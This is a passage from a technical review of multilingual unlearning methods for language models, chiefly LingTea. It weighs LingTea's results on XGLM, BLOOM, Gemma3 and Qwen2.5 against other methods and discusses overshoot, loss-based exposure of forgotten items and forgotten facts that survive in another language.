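Newer experiments suggest that whether copying the teacher or ordinary training works better depends on what the teacher knows. In *Knowledge Beyond Language*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct about 200 invented people in eight languages and compared several unlearning methods, though not LingTea. One of their scores is the chance that a randomly chosen target fact looks more thoroughly forgotten than a randomly chosen fact the model should keep, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. When they removed 1% of the material, gradient ascent scored 0.96 in those eight languages when it copied the teacher and 0.91 when it used ordinary training on retain texts. At 5%, the scores were almost equal, at 0.71 and 0.72. The advantage of copying at 1% fits LingTea's rationale, since this teacher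 had just learned the retain facts in all eight languages.

In *μ²-Bench*, the same group (Hwang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested LingTea on two newer models, Gemma3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. It ranked first of four methods on 58 of 84 measures in the training languages, and on 72 of 84 in languages used only for testing. But the comparison included neither GA+KL nor LingTea with a constant $\kappa$. The models had also learned the invented facts almost perfectly, giving the answer tokens an average probability of at least 99.7% in the training languages. If $\kappa$ is an average over the answers, it would be close to 1 for nearly every retain text, which would make LingTea almost the same as GA+KL. LingTea's success in these tests is therefore better evidence for copying a well-informed teacher than for adapting the weight.

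Hwang and colleagues also changed the method slightly. They used a temperature of 2.0, which does not appear in the 2024 formulas. This setting normally flattens the probabilities before student and teacher are compared. For every method they tested, they used LoRA, a technique that trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the model's original parameters unchanged.

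## How well LingTea forgets, and where it falls short

Choi and colleagues tested LingTea on XGLM and BLOOM, each in sizes of about 0.6 billion and 3 billion parameters. In one experiment, each model had to forget 32 sentences from FLORES-200, a translation benchmark with the same sentences in 206 languages. The researchers used ten of the languages: English, five high-resource languages (French, Spanish, Chinese, Arabic and Vietnamese) and four low-resource ones (Basque, Urdu, Telugu and Swahili). In the other experiment, each model had to forget 32 facts from BMLAMA-53, a set of fill-in-the-blank statements in 53 languages, of which they used nine. They checked for side effects on about a thousand other sentences or facts, and averaged all results over three random seeds.

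Besides GradAscent+, the researchers compared LingTea with *NegTaskVector+*, which trains one copy of the model on the forget set and another on the retain set. It then subtracts the first copy's parameter changes from the original model and adds the second copy's. As a reference point, they also applied LingTea to one language at a time and called this the *Oracle*. This is much slower, but it avoids training on ten languages at once.

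### Forgetting sentences

The table gives results for the larger BLOOM model. Each cell shows memorization accuracy first on the forget set and then on the test sentences, which the model should still predict as well as it did before unlearning.

| Method | English | High-resource languages | Low-resource languages |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Original model | 35.8% / 36.6% | 35.1% / 35.7% | 27.2% / 27.0% |
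| GradAscent+ | 25.5% / 35.6% | 24.1% / 34.5% | 15.0% / 25.2% |
| NegTaskVector+ | 28.7% / 36.6% | 27.9% / 35.6% | 20.0% / 26.5% |
| LingTea | 17.8% / 35.5% | 21.0% / 34.9% | 17.0% / 24.9% |
| Oracle | 13.8% / 35.7% | 13.4% / 35.5% | 9.2% / 26.9% |

LingTea halved accuracy on the English forget sentences and lowered it by about one point on the English test sentences. Across the four models and three language groups, it forgot more than both GradAscent+ and NegTaskVector+ in ten of twelve cases. The two exceptions were low-resource languages on the larger models, where GradAscent+ forgot slightly more. But on the larger XGLM, GradAscent+ also badly damaged performance on low-resource test sentences, raising perplexity from 99 to 6,934, while LingTea raised it to 173.

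LingTea harmed low-resource languages most on both larger models, although its adaptive weight is meant to help them. On the larger BLOOM, test perplexity rose by 19% in English and by 50% in low-resource languages. The Oracle raised it by only 5% in low-resource languages and forgot much more, so handling all the languages in one run worsens the results. On the larger XGLM, LingTea and the Oracle forgot almost equally well in English (19.9% and 19.7%). Choi and colleagues do not explain why the two model families differ.

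A more basic problem with this experiment is that the larger BLOOM showed no sign of having memorized the English forget sentences before unlearning. It predicted 35.8% of their tokens correctly, compared with 36.6% for the English test sentences, and its perplexity was almost the same on both (42.4 and 42.7). A reference model retrained without the forget sentences would presumably also have predicted about 36% of their tokens, so the ideal result on this measure was no change.

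LingTea's 17.8% therefore means that it suppressed the chosen sentences far below the level of unseen text. The experiment shows that LingTea can make chosen sentences improbable in ten languages at once while leaving other sentences mostly intact. It doesn't show that LingTea can remove a memorized passage or that it would stop at the right point.

Perplexity shows the overshoot more clearly. After LingTea, the larger BLOOM had an average perplexity of about 21 million on the English forget sentences, compared with 51 on the test sentences. Picking tokens uniformly at random from BLOOM's vocabulary of about 250,000 would give a perplexity of about 250,000. Anyone who could see the model's probabilities could identify the forgotten sentences by their unusually low probabilities.

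Shao and colleagues measured this kind of exposure for other unlearning methods on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They calculated how often an attacker using the model's loss would rate a forgotten item as more familiar than one the model had never seen. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The retrained reference model scored 0.46. After negative preference optimization, the score was 0.20, so an attacker who reversed the test would be right about 80% of the time.

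### Forgetting facts

The BMLAMA-53 experiment is a better test of removal, because the models did know some of the facts. LingTea's success varied widely between models. On the smaller BLOOM, it reduced probing accuracy on the English forget set from 31.3% to 9.4%. On the smaller XGLM, accuracy fell only from 28.1% to 25.0%.

With 32 facts, each one is worth 3.1 percentage points. The smaller BLOOM went from ten correct English answers to three, and the smaller XGLM from nine to eight. Before unlearning, the models gave even fewer correct answers in most other languages. The smaller XGLM went from four correct answers in French to none, so its perfect score there is based on only four facts. Repeating the runs doesn't make up for the small sample. The original models' scores all correspond to whole numbers of facts out of 32, so the three runs appear to have used the same facts.

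The Oracle reduced the smaller XGLM's accuracy on the English forget set to 5.2%, so the model can forget these facts. But this raised its perplexity on English test statements from 153 to 1,249, while LingTea raised it only to 166. For this model, the aim of keeping perplexity close to the original seems to have allowed little forgetting.

On the larger BLOOM model, GradAscent+ removed slightly more English facts than LingTea, leaving 16.7% compared with 19.8%. But it also reduced accuracy on the English test facts, which the model was meant to keep, from 46.6% to 40.8%. With LingTea, that accuracy was 47.1%. In high-resource languages, LingTea raised test accuracy from 26.8% to 32.0%. This is expected because LingTea trains on retain texts as well as copying the teacher.

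### Other abilities and larger requests

Choi and colleagues also ran the two larger models on five multilingual benchmarks, which test logical inference, pronoun resolution, causal reasoning, story completion and paraphrase recognition. After unlearning with LingTea, the models performed about as well as the originals. This rules out a general collapse, but Shao's team found that models can pass a general test after losing facts closely related to the target.

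LingTea had more difficulty forgetting larger sets of sentences. When the researchers expanded the forget set for the larger BLOOM model to as many as 128 sentences, four times the original number, memorization accuracy fell no further. Removing the sentences in successive batches made no significant difference, although Jang and colleagues had found that it helped with monolingual models. Performance on the test sentences remained stable.

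Going from 32 to 128 sentences in ten languages raised the number of texts from 320 to 1,280, a fourfold increase. Choi and colleagues suggest the increase is fortyfold because the difficulty multiplies with the number of languages, but their smallest experiment already used ten languages. Whatever the cause of the difficulty, 128 sentences is little compared with a book or the data of many people, which a developer may have to remove.

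The researchers acknowledge three limitations. Their data came from general sources and contained nothing private or copyrighted. They lacked the computing power to test models with 7 billion parameters or more. They also assumed that the forget set and the retain set are cleanly separate, but a person's address, for example, might appear in other documents or in different words.

In later work with other methods, the effect of wording varied. Shao and colleagues reworded questions about forgotten facts and found that scores changed by less than four points, mostly downward. *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning* (Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which wording mattered more. After unlearning, the probability a model assigned to an author's correct name, adjusted for answer length, was 0.83 when the request began with "Tell me" and 0.62 when it was phrased as a question.

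The 2024 experiments also used the same languages for unlearning and testing, so they could not show whether a fact removed in ten languages was still available in an eleventh. Adding every language to the training run would require translating each request into all of them, and Skow and colleagues found that unlearning in all languages did more damage to retained facts and to multilingual text generation.

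### A retest on newer models

In *μ²-Bench*, Hwang and colleagues address several of these gaps. They invented 250 people and gave each one 20 attributes, such as a job, a favorite animal and a greatest fear. They then wrote a question and answer about each attribute in 12 languages. They trained Gemma3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B in four languages on 200 of the people, then had the models unlearn two, six or ten of them (1%, 3% or 5%). The other 50 served as examples the models had never seen.

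The researchers tested the models in the four training languages and in four hold-out languages. In Setting 1, the training languages were English, German, Indonesian and Afrikaans, and the hold-out languages were Spanish, Latvian, Chinese and Urdu. In Setting 2, the training languages were Chinese, Greek, Macedonian and Thai.

LingTea was compared with gradient ascent alone, gradient ascent combined with ordinary training on retain texts, and negative preference optimization. It ranked first in 58 of 84 comparisons in the training languages and 72 of 84 in the hold-out languages. Each set of 84 covers two models, two settings, three request sizes and seven measures. The measures overlap a good deal, so the wins are far from independent.

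Ranking first is also weak evidence of how much a model forgot. The table shows the share of questions about the target people that the models still answered correctly in Setting 1 after unlearning 3% of the people. Another language model judged whether each answer had the right meaning.

| Method | Gemma3, training languages | Gemma3, hold-out languages | Qwen2.5, training languages | Qwen2.5, hold-out languages |
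|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Before unlearning | 100% | 80% | 100% | 41% |
| Gradient ascent | 100% | 79% | 97% | 37% |
| Gradient ascent + retain training | 100% | 78% | 88% | 33% |
| Negative preference optimization | 100% | 78% | 96% | 36% |
| LingTea | 92% | 71% | 35% | 16% |

LingTea ranks first in every column, but Gemma3 still gave 92% of the supposedly forgotten answers in the training languages and 71% in the hold-out languages, which were not used in the unlearning. Qwen2.5 forgot much more. It gave 16% of the answers in the hold-out languages, not far above the 10% or so expected from picking at random from the benchmark's lists of possible values.

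LingTea changed Gemma3 more than the model's answers suggest. The average probability Gemma3 gave to the correct answers in the training languages fell from almost 100% to 50%, but the correct answer often remained the most probable one. In the smallest request in Setting 1, negative preference optimization erased more from Gemma3 than LingTea did, leaving 83% of answers correct in the training languages, compared with 92% for LingTea.

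Qwen2.5 had the opposite problem. Hwang and colleagues measured how easily an attacker could tell the target people from 50 people the model had never seen, relative to a retrained reference model. A score of zero matches the reference, a negative score means the targets still look too familiar, and a positive score means they look too unfamiliar. In the hold-out languages, LingTea took Qwen2.5 from −60 to +75, so it ended up further from the reference than it began. Gemma3 went from −82 to −9, which is much closer to the reference by this measure, even though it still gave most of the answers.

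Other methods can overshoot too. Skow and colleagues set 100% removal as the point where a model matches one that never learned the facts. When they combined gradient ascent with retain training, removal in other languages averaged 110.5%. If Choi and colleagues had used such a scale, they could not have treated the lowest forget-set score as the best.

The retest does not isolate the effect of κ, and only one of the three competing methods used any retain data. Part of LingTea's lead over the other two may therefore come from its use of retain data.

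The paper's appendix offers a clue to why LingTea forgot more. For each method, the researchers chose a learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, with the aim of keeping the probability of the retained answers at 90% of its original level in the training languages. In the 3% test in Setting 1, this allowed LingTea a learning rate about twice as high as its closest competitor's. Better protection of other facts seems to have let the researchers use larger steps to erase the target facts. That supports LingTea's retain loss as a whole, but a fixed mixture of copying and ordinary training might have done just as well.

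### Facts that survive in another language

An average for each language also doesn't show how many facts survive in at least one language. Suppose a model forgets most of 32 facts but still gives six of them in each of four languages. Someone who tries every language could recover only six facts if the same six survive in each, but 24 if they are all different.

The published results for LingTea do not show how many facts remain available in at least one language. On the larger BLOOM, LingTea left about six correct answers in English and between one and three in each of the other eight languages. The total could be from about 6 to about 23 of the 32 facts, depending on how much these answers overlap across languages.

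In *Knowledge Beyond Language*, Hwang and colleagues propose two scores that treat a fact as one item across all its languages. The *Knowledge Separability Score* first gives each fact a forgetting score, such as 0.75 if the model still answers correctly in two of eight languages. One version then compares target facts with retained facts in pairs, and another checks whether the facts with the highest forgetting scores are the targets.

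The second version matters because there are so few targets. In the 1% test, only 38 of 3,800 facts were targets, so if 2% of the other facts looked equally forgotten, they would outnumber the targets by about two to one. Pruning, which removes selected parts of a model, scored 0.91 on the first version in the training languages but only 0.12 on the second, because it had damaged many facts it should have left alone. Negative preference optimization scored 0.99 on the first version and 0.88 on the second.

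The *Knowledge Persistence Score* measures, among the target facts a model fails to give in one language, the share it still gives in another. Hwang and colleagues report it for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after negative preference optimization in eight languages at once. In the 3% test, the model still gave 37% of such facts, on average, in each of the other seven training languages. It gave 12% in each of the two hold-out languages, Afrikaans and Spanish, where it had never learned the facts directly. Facts it failed to give in English were the least likely to survive elsewhere, at 17% in the other training languages.

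The five methods in that study did not include LingTea, and *μ²-Bench* adopted only the separability score. It is therefore still unknown how often LingTea removes a fact in one language but leaves it in another.

An unlearned model can also reveal a fact by switching languages within a single answer. In *μ²-Bench*, Hwang and colleagues describe a model that had learned that an invented man, Terrance Costa, was afraid of wolves. After unlearning, when they asked it in English about his biggest fear, it replied that it was "the Fear of lobos", using the Spanish word for "wolves". The model was Gemma3, and the unlearning method was negative preference optimization, not LingTea.

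Unlearning likely lowered the probability of the word "wolves" without removing the idea behind it, so the Spanish word for the same idea ranked first instead. This fits the evidence from Xiang and colleagues that unlearning mostly affects the late layers, where a model turns concepts into words. Memorization accuracy would count the answer as a success because the model no longer predicts "wolves", although anyone who understands Spanish can read the secret. The judge in *μ²-Bench* compares meanings, so it would count the answer as a leak.

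However, a change of language does not always reveal the fact. When asked about the job of Costa's mother, who was a teacher, the same model answered with the Portuguese word for "gardener". An earlier paper from the same group, *Uncovering the Potential Risks in Unlearning* (2025), linked this kind of language confusion to unlearning in English alone.

Skow and colleagues found that 6.5% to 12.9% of answers mixed languages, depending on the model and the languages they chose for unlearning. Models may also mix languages without unlearning, so these rates are an upper limit on its effect. Requesting a reply in another language seems to be a poor way to recover forgotten facts. When Shao and colleagues did this, the average overlap with the correct answer fell from 0.066 to 0.024, although a few language pairs, such as Arabic questions with Thai answers, still leaked more than most.
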